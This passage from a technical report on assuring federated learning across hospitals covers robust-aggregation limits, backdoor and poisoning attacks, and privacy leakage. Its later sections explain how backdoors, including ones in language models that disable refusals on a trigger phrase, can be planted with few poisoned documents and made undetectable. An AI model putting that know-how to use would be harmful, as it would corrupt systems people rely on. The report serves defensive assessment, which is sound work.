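A smaller κ means a better rule. The smallest possible value is f/(n − 2f), or 0.125 for one bad hospital in ten. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) collects formulas that give 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for the median and 6.75 for Krum. These values set worst-case limits on the error, and the errors in the table are much smaller. The limit rises with the spread of the honest updates, because the more they differ, the further an attacker can shift the result. If all the honest hospitals sent the same update, each rule would return it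 exactly.

The designers must also choose f without knowing the true number of bad clients. Chen and colleagues found that if the designers guess too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the hospital that sent 0.30 also turns bad and sends −51.8, while the trimmed mean still removes only one value from each end. One of the bad values stays in the average, and the result is −6.32.

If the designers overestimate how many clients are faulty or malicious, the best possible κ gets worse, even when every client is honest. It is at least g/(n − f − g), where n is the number of clients, g is the designers' guess and f is the true number of faulty or malicious clients. For ten honest hospitals, a guess of one gives a lower bound of 1/9, and a guess of four gives 4/6, which is six times as large. This happens because a server that prepares for more bad clients discards more honest information.

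### Adapting the rules to different hospitals

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, pointed out that most defences of the time assumed identical data at all clients, and they designed attacks that defeated those defences when the data differed. Their remedy, *bucketing*, puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averages vary less than single updates, so differences between honest clients are less likely to mask a bad update.

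If ten hospitals are grouped in pairs, the server compares five averages. One bad hospital corrupts one of the five, which doubles the bad share from 10% to 20%. Three bad hospitals in different pairs corrupt three of the five, a majority. Without pairing, the median could have withstood four bad hospitals. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that pairing can lower the share of bad participants that the server can tolerate from a half to a quarter.

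*Nearest-neighbour mixing* avoids random groups. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, again counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example with −51.8, the nine updates closest to each honest update are the nine honest ones, so each honest update is replaced by their average, 0.20. The bad hospital's update is replaced by −5.59. Both the median and the trimmed mean then return exactly 0.20.

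The proven benefit of mixing depends on how rare bad clients are. By the formulas in Chen and colleagues, mixing lowers the upper bound on κ from 6.1 to 0.57 for Krum with 10 bad clients among 1,000. For one bad hospital among ten, mixing raises the bound from 6.75 to 7.0. Mixing may still help ten hospitals in practice, as it does in the example, but the proof does not show that it will.

### The limit for any training method

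Better rules can only go so far. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a limit that applies to every training method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They measure success by the average loss over the honest clients, L_H. A method is *(f, ε)-resilient* if, with f Byzantine clients of unknown identity, it still outputs a model θ̂ for which

L_H(θ̂) − (the lowest possible value of L_H) ≤ ε

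In other words, the honest clients' average loss is at most ε higher than it had to be. No method can promise this unless there is some limit on how much the honest clients differ. Allouah and colleagues use a condition called *(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity*. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is its slope in every parameter, and the condition is that for every possible model θ,

average over honest clients of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² × ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

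The left side measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. G covers the difference that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. B allows the difference to grow as the model moves away from that point.

Clients A and B from the client drift example show why G alone is not enough. Their slopes are x and 9(x − 10). At the shared optimum, x = 9, the slopes are +9 and −9, so the left side is 81. At x = 0, the slopes are 0 and −90, and the left side is 2,025. The left side keeps growing as x moves further away, so no fixed G is large enough when B is zero. With B = 1, the condition holds for every x if G = 15. It also holds with B = 2 and G = 10, so more than one pair of values fits the same clients.

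The theorem states that a method can be (f, ε)-resilient only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

Here μ is the minimum curvature of the honest clients' average loss, which indicates how sharply that loss rises away from its lowest point. The first condition sets the *breakdown point*, the share of bad clients at which all guarantees fail. When the share is lower, the second gives an error that no method can guarantee to avoid.

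| B | Bad share must be below | Most bad hospitals among ten | Unavoidable error with one bad hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 4 | G²/(64μ) |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | G²/(56μ) |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | G²/(32μ) |
| 3 | 1/11 | 0 | no limit |

With B = 2, ten hospitals can tolerate one bad participant but not two, and the unavoidable error with one is twice what it would be at B = 0. Once B reaches about 2.8, the hospitals have no guarantee of tolerating even one.

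Staying below the breakdown point does not guarantee that a particular rule is safe. Allouah and colleagues prove that training with a robust rule converges if κ × B² is less than 1. With one bad hospital in ten, the best conceivable κ is 0.125, which would meet this condition at B = 2, but they knew of no rule that achieves it. The trimmed mean has a κ of 0.84, so the proof applies only up to a B of about 1.09. A developer using the trimmed mean at B = 2 therefore could not cite the theorem as proof that training converges.

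In experiments, aggregation rules also failed well before half the clients were Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of a single handwritten digit, then added between one and nine Byzantine clients that reversed the direction of their updates. The trimmed mean, the median, Krum and a fourth rule, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. This split of the data was extreme, so the one-quarter threshold may not apply to hospitals.

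### Two federations that look the same

The idea behind the proof can be shown with ten hospitals and one parameter x. Hospital 1 has the loss 4(x − 11)², which is lowest at 11. Hospitals 2 to 9 each have the loss 0.05x², which is lowest at 0 but so flat that nearby values of x give almost the same loss. Hospital 10 has the loss 4x², which is also lowest at 0 but much steeper.

In one scenario, hospital 10 has invented its data and the other nine are honest. The best model for those nine is x = 10, because hospital 1's loss depends strongly on x and the other eight hospitals' losses hardly depend on it at all. In the other scenario, hospital 1 has invented its data and hospitals 2 to 10 are honest, so the best model for the honest hospitals is x = 0. The server receives the same ten sets of updates in both scenarios. It can't tell from them which hospital is dishonest, because that hospital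 follows the training procedure on data that a real hospital could have had.

The server must give the same answer in both scenarios, whatever rule it uses. The safest choice is x = 5, which leaves the honest hospitals' average loss about 12.2 above its minimum in either scenario. Any other value does worse in one of them. Collecting more updates or comparing them with a cleverer rule does not change this.

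To get the general result, Allouah and colleagues flatten the middle group's losses and move the two optima further apart. B limits the differences in steepness, and G limits the separation between the optima. Below the breakdown point, these limits allow only a finite distance, which gives the error formula. At or above it, the distance and the error can both grow without bound while the condition still holds.

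The theorem assumes that between zero and half of the clients are bad, that G is positive, and that the honest clients' average loss is smooth and *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a fixed bowl. A neural network's loss does not have that shape, but using one does not remove the limit, because a method meant for all smooth losses must also handle bowl-shaped ones, including the same examples. Allouah and colleagues restate the bound for such methods in terms of how flat the honest clients' average loss is where training ends. With one bad hospital in ten and B = 2, these methods cannot guarantee a squared slope below G²/16 there.

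These are worst cases over all federations with the same G, B and curvature limits. A particular group of hospitals with B = 2 may tolerate two malicious members, for instance because the attackers are unskilled, but the developers can't prove in advance that it will.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about one common family of methods, gradient descent with a robust rule. Its proof uses two honest clients with slightly different losses and a rule that meets the formal definition of (f, κ)-robustness. Training with that rule is ordinary training on a different loss from the one the clients were meant to minimise. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, does not remove the error. So training can settle on the wrong model even when the aggregation rule is certified as robust in this sense.

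### What the developers have to assume

An assurance case that relies on robust aggregation needs values for f, G and B, and the server can't work them out from the updates. G and B describe how much the honest clients differ, so measuring them requires knowing which clients are honest, and robust aggregation is meant to work without that knowledge. If the server includes a bad hospital in the calculation, the values will also reflect that hospital's updates. If it leaves out the most unusual hospital, it may underestimate how much honest hospitals differ. Allouah and colleagues note that tight values are hard to find even in their experiments, where they knew which clients were honest, and they used a heuristic approximation.

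Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, try to replace these assumed numbers with statistically meaningful quantities. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, they show that the effect of B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of new examples each client uses per round. With enough examples, training converges for any fixed κ, so the requirement that κ × B² be below 1 no longer restricts the choice of rule.

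This is an improvement for the problems it covers, but its assumptions exclude much of what makes hospitals difficult. Every honest client's inputs must have the same variances and correlations, which gives all the clients' true losses the same steepness. This rules out Allouah's two scenarios, which depend on differences in steepness, and hospitals with different scanners would probably violate the assumption. Clients must also draw fresh data in every round, whereas each of the ten hospitals would reuse the same 1,000 scans. Even under these assumptions, part of the error does not shrink with more data, and up to a constant it equals κ times the real differences between the clients' best models. More scans would reduce the noise in a children's hospital's update, but they would not reduce the differences between its patients and adults.

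Developers have to justify the number of bad clients, f, with evidence from outside the mathematics. Signed contracts, checks of the installed software and visits to sample the labels could support a claim that at most one hospital in ten is bad. The developers should state this claim as a condition and show what happens if it fails. An assessor can examine a statement such as "the error is at most this much if no more than one hospital is faulty and B is no more than 1", but not a bare claim that the system "uses Byzantine-robust aggregation".

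Outside evidence can also help the server distinguish the two scenarios. One source is the model utility test from the previous section, in which the server tests each contribution on examples it holds. Chen and colleagues object that such examples may resemble the clients' private data and so raise privacy concerns. Using public scans would avoid that problem, but the test would still be biased against unusual hospitals. Both this test and robust rules require access to the separate updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

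### When the unusual hospital is honest

Suppose the tenth hospital treats children and honestly sends an update of 2.0. The plain average is 0.38. The median and trimmed mean are both 0.21, while Krum gives 0.20, as does nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. The server would get the same results if an attacker sent 2.0, because the server has no other information about the hospital.

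If this happens in every round, the final model may be close to one trained without the children's hospital. The trimmed mean can be especially harmful here because it discards extreme values separately for each parameter, so it may keep the hospital's contribution where children resemble adults and lose it where they differ. The server's log would still list ten hospitals in every round, and an assessor who read only the log would conclude that the model had learned from 10,000 scans.

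Evidence is limited on how much this reduces accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared aggregation rules on small photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Without an attack, plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, the median reached 84.2%, and Krum reached only 46.9%. Krum's low accuracy is expected, because it keeps a single client's update and discards the rest. *Multi-Krum*, which averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%.

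The trimmed mean appears not to reduce performance in these figures, but they are overall averages, which can hide a large loss at one client. The developers can check for this by training once with plain averaging and once with the robust rule, then comparing the scores hospital by hospital. If a hospital does much worse with the robust rule, either the server has been discarding its honest updates or the rule has kept out its bad data. Somebody has to look at the hospital's scans to find out which.

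Agnostic training would instead give such a hospital more influence, whether or not its data is sound. Alternatively, each hospital could fine-tune the finished global model on its own scans. This could help the children's hospital, but Shejwalkar and colleagues warn that it can't repair a badly corrupted model. The assessor would also have ten models to approve.

### Are laboratory attacks realistic?

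Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research exaggerates the danger of malicious updates. Studies of attacks that aim to make a model worse overall typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. For an app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. To control that many, the attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a large botnet or take over a popular app, and then update the malicious code whenever the training software changed. Such an attacker could make money more easily by stealing bank logins.

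They propose much lower ceilings on the share of phones an attacker might control. The ceiling is 0.1% for an attacker who can only feed bad data to the official training program, and 0.01% for one who breaks into phones and sends invented updates. These figures come from surveys and discussions among specialists, and nobody has measured them. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such systems and so has relevant experience and an interest in the answer.

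At these shares, robust rules lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy under any attack tested, on three datasets. *Norm bounding*, the simplest rule, did about as well as the complicated ones. It shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit to that limit, then averages as usual. It doesn't compare clients' updates with each other, whereas Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 phones. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with invented updates from 0.1% of clients, norm bounding lost less than 5 points, and multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also effective against bad data.

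This reply is convincing for phones, as long as the server uses at least norm bounding. Allouah's theorem also supports it, because with 0.01% of clients bad, the guarantee holds until B reaches about 100.

The further claim that even a plain average is safe is more doubtful. It assumes that the server rarely selects a bad phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that, under a plain average, one selected phone sending invented updates stops further learning. Their experiments used 25 to 50 clients per round. If 0.01% of phones are bad, a round of 50 phones includes a bad one about once in 200 times. With 6,500 phones per round, the number used for Gboard's Japanese model, almost half of all rounds include one.

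They also recorded the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so a model that an attacker ruined halfway through would still be scored on its best earlier round. This is fair only if the developers can recognise the best version and go back to it. The reported losses are also inconsistent. When 0.01% of clients sent invented updates on a handwriting dataset, the introduction gives a fall in accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, while the detailed results describe a loss of about 2 points. An assessor should still ask for norm bounding, since it adds very little overhead. These tests cover only general damage, so backdoors need separate treatment.

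In a federation of ten hospitals, the smallest possible share of bad participants is one hospital, or 10%. That is a thousand times the 0.01% ceiling for invented updates from phones. Under the theorem, one bad hospital is enough to defeat every guarantee if B is about 2.8 or more.

For institutions, the argument therefore rests on motive and access. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it impractical for banks and hospitals to send invented updates, because they are bound by contract, use professionally maintained software and risk criminal liability. They tested only bad data that an institution's customers or patients might supply, and found that it had no effect even when the server took a plain average of the updates. But they either spread the compromised people over 50 institutions or concentrated them in a few, and filling one institution out of 50 with bad data corrupts 2% of the federation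 rather than 10%.

Contracts are a good reason to think a hospital will not attack its partners, but they give much weaker protection against a mislabelled archive or an outdated training program. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that an attack and an accidental failure look the same to a detection method. Among ten hospitals, a careless client is more likely than a malicious one. The assessor can have someone check the software version and a sample of the labels at every site before training begins, which isn't possible with phones. If the children's hospital passes, the developers have a reason to keep its update of 2.0 at full weight, which they could not have got from the updates alone.

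## What testing a finished model cannot rule out

The attacks in the previous section make the global model worse overall, so a good set of test scans would reveal the damage. A backdoor leaves the overall score almost unchanged, because it affects only a few inputs that the attacker chooses. For the ten hospitals, those inputs might be scans with a small mark (a *trigger*) in one corner, which the model always classifies as healthy. They might also be genuine but unusual scans, such as those of patients with a rare implant.

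Researchers describe a backdoored model by its accuracy on normal inputs and its *attack success rate*, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs for which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. An assessor can measure the accuracy, but Andreina, Marson and colleagues point out in *BaFFLe* (2020) that defenders can't measure the success rate, because only the attacker knows which inputs to try.

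### More people who could plant one

Someone who wants to plant a backdoor in a centrally trained model needs access to one organisation's data or code. Access to any of the ten hospitals may be enough in the federation, since each one changes the model in every round and nobody else sees its scans. If each hospital independently had a 1% chance of employing someone willing and able to plant a backdoor, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%. When a model is trained through a phone app, anyone who installs the app can take part in the training.

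Averaging also makes the attack harder, because nine honest updates dilute a malicious tenth, and later honest training can overwrite a hidden behaviour. Andreina and colleagues note that backdoors planted early, while the model is still changing quickly, tend to vanish within a round. But once the model has settled, one malicious client in a single round can be enough to plant a backdoor if the server takes a plain average. An assessor who can examine only some of the rounds should therefore start with the late ones.

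### How many random cases a test needs

Suppose the backdoor affects 1 in 100,000 of the scans that the model will meet. The chance that a test of n random scans includes none of them is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

A test set of 10,000 scans, as many as all ten hospitals used for training, has a 90.5% chance of containing no affected scans and so missing the backdoor. The assessor needs about 300,000 scans for a 95% chance of including at least one that is affected.

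| Random test scans | Chance of missing every affected scan | Affected scans expected | Ordinary errors expected at 94% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.1 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 1 | 6,000 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 3 | 18,000 |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.01% | 10 | 60,000 |

The last column shows why a hit may still go unnoticed. In a test of 300,000 scans, the assessor would see about three backdoor errors among 18,000 ordinary ones, and each would look like any other missed tumour. To find the pattern, someone would have to notice that the three scans share a feature, collect more scans with that feature, and find that the model nearly always gets them wrong. Even that would not prove an attack, because a model trained on too few patients with a rare implant could fail in the same way.

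One error in 100,000 may well be acceptable if the fault is accidental, but an attacker can choose when the affected inputs appear. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest company. The company could then charge loan applicants for advice on how to alter their applications slightly so that the model always approves them. Such applications would be almost absent from the bank's test data, but their frequency after the sale would depend on how many applicants bought the advice.

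If a trigger never occurs naturally, random sampling won't find it. There are also too many possible marks for an assessor to add each one to the test images and see what happens. A 3 × 3 square has 900 possible positions in an image of 32 × 32 pixels, and there are 512 ways to fill it with black and white pixels, which makes 460,800 marks even without colours, other shapes or larger sizes. Search programs therefore start from the model and look for a small change that pushes many different images towards the same answer. They need an assumption about what the trigger looks like, so an assessor who finds nothing can report only that the model showed no sign of a trigger of that kind.

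### Backdoors in rare but genuine inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied backdoors that need no added mark. The study used *edge cases*, real inputs rare enough to be missing from the usual training and test data. It simulated five federations.

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small photographs | 200 | 10 | Calls one airline's planes trucks |
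| Reading digits | 3,383 | 30 | Reads 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s |
| Classifying larger photographs | 1,000 | 10 | Mislabels people in certain traditional dress |
| Judging the mood of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Calls praise for one film director negative |
| Predicting the next word | 80,000 | 100 | Completes sentences about Athens negatively |

Wang and colleagues report that malicious clients could plant these behaviours when they made up only 0.5% to 1% of all clients. When attackers took part less often, the backdoor developed more slowly, but it still appeared with enough training.

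They also tested five defences on three of the tasks, with one malicious client in every tenth round. The defences were norm bounding (also called clipping), Krum, multi-Krum, a rule based on a multi-dimensional median, and a little random noise added to the global model. Attackers who could send any update they liked got past all five, and Krum sometimes helped them by selecting the malicious update. Attackers who could only feed bad data to the official training program got past norm bounding and the median rule, but Krum stopped them on the photographs and the tweets, and multi-Krum stopped them on the photographs.

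The researchers do not claim that their attacks would defeat every possible defence, and they list the data-only attack's failure against Krum as a weakness. The attacks weakened when honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the same rare inputs, though they remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of those examples. Smaller networks were harder to backdoor but less accurate at their main task.

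Given the effect of honest examples, the ten hospitals could list rare devices and conditions before training and check that several hospitals have correctly labelled scans of each. This would also help against honest mistakes. If only one hospital treats patients with a certain implant and its staff mislabel those scans, the model may learn the same hidden fault an attacker would have planted.

Rejecting unusual updates is a poor substitute for that check. In one of Wang's experiments, ten honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of the airline's planes, and Krum never accepted an update from any of them. In another, Krum excluded an honest client with 588 pictures of a different airline's planes, and the global model then recognised those planes poorly. The only hospital whose patients have a rare implant would be in the same position as the children's hospital in the previous section.

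### Whether clipping and noise are enough

Wang's subtitle, "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning", is a reply to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), in which Sun, Kairouz and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attackers tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s, while honest clients held correctly labelled versions of those digits. Without a defence, the attack weakened once fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

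When one attacker took part in every round (3.3% of clients), limiting each update to a length of 3 stopped the attack and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely affected them. A limit of 5 was too loose alone, but it worked when the server also added a little noise. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the limit, so this test was stricter than many.

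Their evidence is good for attacks that rely on oversized updates. But they warned that better attacks might exist within the same size limit, and Wang and colleagues reported some a year later. Clipping and noise were also less effective in other settings. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. With clipping, the backdoors still succeeded about 62%, 60% and 70% of the time. Adding noise reduced the first two rates only to 57% and 55%.

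In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that limits and noise strong enough to stop their attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. At milder settings, the attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of a round's participants, a share that one hospital in a round of ten would exceed.

Norm bounding still forces an attacker to be more skilled. If the developers report the limit, the noise and the accuracy lost at each hospital, they can use it to support a claim about simple attacks, but not a claim that the model contains no backdoor.

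### Newer defences and attacks

Recent defences check updates of any length for signs of a backdoor. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, observed that when clients plant a backdoor, their models' internal responses to different images tend to vary less than those of honest clients' models. Under their method, the server runs each client's model on 64 of the server's own images, measures this variation along with several other signs, and shrinks the updates of suspicious clients. They tested it on six datasets against nine attacks. When the clients' data differed, the backdoors succeeded about 1.67% of the time on average, and ordinary accuracy stayed within 1.5% of its level without an attack.

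This defence assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. It also requires the server to see each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents. One of its two filters looks partly for clients that resemble one another because they are trying to insert the same backdoor. In the ten-hospital federation, a lone malicious hospital has no other malicious client to resemble, so that sign might be missing.

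*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) studied networks in which participants exchange models directly with their neighbours instead of through a server. With one attacker among 16 participants, the attack's success rate averaged more than 60% across the honest participants' models and more than 80% among the attacker's direct neighbours. In the proposed defence, each participant tries to reconstruct a trigger from every model it receives, then compares the result with what the sender's other neighbours found. Reconstructions of a real trigger look alike, while false alarms caused by differences in local data look like random specks and don't match. The defence reduced success rates from over 70% to below 7%.

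That comparison cleverly uses an advantage unique to collaborations, which is that several parties with different data can examine the same model. But each participant needs enough honest neighbours, and the method mainly targets small marks confined to one part of an image, not features such as an implant or an unusual body shape. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used natural-looking triggers and achieved attack success rates of about 60% to 100% against five aggregation rules, with two malicious clients out of eight. They warn that tests using only artificial marks can overstate a system's robustness.

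BaFFLe, the older method from Andreina and colleagues, doesn't require access to individual updates. After each round, a random group of clients tests the new global model on their own data and votes on whether to keep it. They look for sudden changes in the errors for each class compared with earlier versions of the model, because planting a backdoor often disturbs other predictions slightly. The method detected up to 100% of the attacks on two image datasets, with false alarms in fewer than 5% of cases, even though none of the voting clients held any of the affected inputs. It requires an honest majority among the clients chosen in each round. It also requires earlier versions of the model, so an assessor who receives only the finished one can't apply it.

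None of these figures applies directly to the ten hospitals. As with robust aggregation, success against known attacks is weak evidence of success against new ones. The developers could strengthen their case by having an independent team plant a backdoor in a test copy of the federation, then checking whether their defence catches it.

### What the hardness result shows

Wang and colleagues also prove that detecting backdoors is *NP-hard* in general. Roughly, this means that a fast method for solving every case of the problem would also give fast solutions to a large family of well-known problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

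The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of yes/no values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the values. With 100 values, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Wang and colleagues show how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a neural network that differs from a given correct function on at least one input if and only if the problem has a solution. A program that could always tell quickly whether a network matches its correct function could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

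The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that some networks are hard to check. The networks in the proof were built to be hard to check, whereas a diagnostic network is trained on scans. Airlines face NP-hard scheduling problems and still produce workable timetables. The successes of Sun's clipping and the newer defences are consistent with the theorem, because stopping many known attacks is much easier than settling every possible case.

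The result is also less relevant to an assessor than it first appears, because the formal problem counts any difference from the correct function as a backdoor. A diagnostic model with 94% accuracy differs from the correct function on 6% of scans, and an assessor would usually find one of these errors within the first few dozen scans. The assessor needs to know whether somebody planted some of the errors, which the theorem does not cover. In the formal problem, the defender can also compare the model with the correct function, which nobody has for medical scans.

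Wang and colleagues prove that a network with a backdoor can differ from one without it only in a region so small that methods that follow the slope of the network's output will almost certainly miss it. Suppose, for example, that a network reads images of 784 pixels and responds only when their average brightness is above three-quarters of the maximum. If every pixel is random, fewer than one image in 10⁴² is that bright. The output is flat for all other images, so its slope gives a search program no direction to follow. But real images are not random pixels, and a tester who tried a plain white image would trigger the response immediately. Knowing which inputs are plausible can make a search much easier than the theorem suggests.

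### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion because they design backdoors to be hard to find. Their proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions similar to those behind secure communication. An "efficient" test here means one whose running time grows manageably with the size of the problem.

One method of building a backdoor works for any model and uses *digital signatures*, which let a computer confirm who issued a message. The attacker holds a secret key and can alter any input slightly to get a chosen answer. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It applies to testers who run the model on inputs of their choice, in any number that is feasible. Someone who inspects the network's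 parameters might still notice the added computation, since this method does not hide it.

Another construction plants a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with the complete model and its training data. The attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. But the proof covers just two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, and it assumes that specific mathematical problems are hard to solve. Developers normally train every layer of a network for many steps after the random start. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that training.

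These attackers control the whole training process or its random numbers. In a federation, the server's operator or the supplier of the initial model is more likely to have that control than a hospital is. A hospital could gain similar power over the parameters if the server took a plain average, which is another reason to use norm bounding. To guard against the server, the hospitals could generate the initial random numbers together, using a protocol that gives a fair result if at least one of them is honest. A proof that the server ran the agreed program would not rule out tampering with the random numbers unless it also covered them.

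Defenders are in a better position if the attacker can only supply wrong labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that both works reliably and is impossible for a defender to reconstruct. The attacker relies on training to produce a model that recognises the trigger from labelled examples, and a defender with an equally large set of examples could use the same procedure to produce one too. If the rule is too complicated for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training could not have learned it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

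The defender in this proof already has many inputs that set off the backdoor and many that don't. An assessor looking at a new model doesn't have these inputs, so the result is more useful for investigating a known incident than for approving a product. The proof also excludes attackers who change the parameters directly, as a hospital does when it sends an invented update. In a federation, repeating the attacker's procedure exactly would also require the other hospitals' scans.

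Goldwasser and colleagues describe a method that can protect against a backdoor without finding it. The method runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers, so a trigger that changes the input only slightly loses its effect. It gives no guarantee against a trigger larger than the noise, and adding more noise makes the diagnosis less accurate. It also doesn't protect against Wang's edge cases, because the scan of a patient with a rare implant can trigger the backdoor without being altered.

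### Language models trained by several parties

Suppose the ten hospitals also *fine-tune* a language model together (train an existing model further on their own examples), perhaps to draft medical letters. The model's original developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but one hospital's data might weaken those refusals for everyone.

Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, showed that malicious clients can do serious damage of this kind by training on examples of unsafe behaviour, which can be generated automatically. The server could hardly distinguish these clients from honest ones by comparing their models. To repair the model, the server generated examples of safe behaviour and trained the finished model on them, without having to identify the malicious clients. The finding is about malicious clients as a group,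 so it doesn't settle whether one hospital in ten could do such damage.

A general loss of refusals is fairly easy to detect. If the original model refuses 95% of 200 dangerous requests and the fine-tuned model refuses 60%, chance can't explain the difference. Any federation that fine-tunes a language model should run this comparison before releasing the model, and again after any repair.

The test would miss a model that refuses normally unless a request contains a certain phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, which is far too many to try. Further training may not remove such a backdoor either, if none of the new examples contains the phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls a network's structure can build a backdoor that survives any amount of standard further training. A client that only sends updates does not have that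 control, but the result shows that developers can't assume retraining will remove a backdoor they haven't found.

Planting a backdoor may also take less malicious data than people expect. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and found that the number of malicious documents needed stayed nearly constant. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share needed fell by roughly the same factor. They found the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

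Suppose an attack on a federation needed only 200 bad documents and each hospital held 1,000 documents. A single hospital could supply all 200, which would be 2% of the text in a ten-hospital project and 0.02% in a project with 1,000 hospitals. Souly and colleagues did not study federations, however, and an attacker might need more bad documents if they all sit with one client, because the server dilutes that client's update and may also clip it. Until somebody has measured this effect, developers shouldn't argue that a client is harmless because it holds only a tiny share of the text.

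## How hiding individual updates protects privacy and removes evidence

Robust aggregation and most of the backdoor defences described so far require the server to examine each client's update. But an update can reveal information about the client's data, so many federations hide individual updates from the server. An assessor then loses the evidence those defences would have produced.

### What an update can reveal

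A very simple model might score a scan by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. After one training step on one scan, the change to each weight equals the change to the constant times the brightness of that pixel. The server can therefore recover the whole scan by dividing each weight's change by the constant's change. For example, if the constant changed by 0.2 and three of the weights changed by 0.06, 0.02 and 0.10, those three pixels had brightnesses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5.

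A hospital's real update mixes many scans and many training steps, so division is not enough. In a *gradient inversion* attack, an attacker can instead start with a random image, calculate the update it would have produced, and adjust the image until the calculated update matches the real one. *The Federation Strikes Back*, a survey by Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), notes that the server is well placed to try this because it receives each client's updates over many rounds and chooses the model that clients train. The survey adds that federated averaging gives some protection, since the server receives only the net result of many local steps.

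Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, recovered microscope images of computer chips from federated training. Larger models, higher resolution and limited access to the correct labels made the attack harder. According to the European Union report, reconstruction is difficult and is likely to work for only a fraction of the training data. That is only partly reassuring for a hospital, because an attacker who recovered 1% of the scans from 1,000 patients, at one scan each, would still have the scans of ten patients.

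### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. For example, clients A, B and C might have one-parameter updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a *mask*, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 6, A and C on 1, and B and C on 1.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
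| A | 4 | +6 and +1 | 11 |
| B | 7 | −6 and +1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 and −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server divides 12 by three and gets the same average as it would from the unmasked updates. If C's update is 100 instead of 1, C sends 98 and the sum is 111. If the expected sum is around 12, the server can detect that something has gone wrong, but it can't identify which client caused it.

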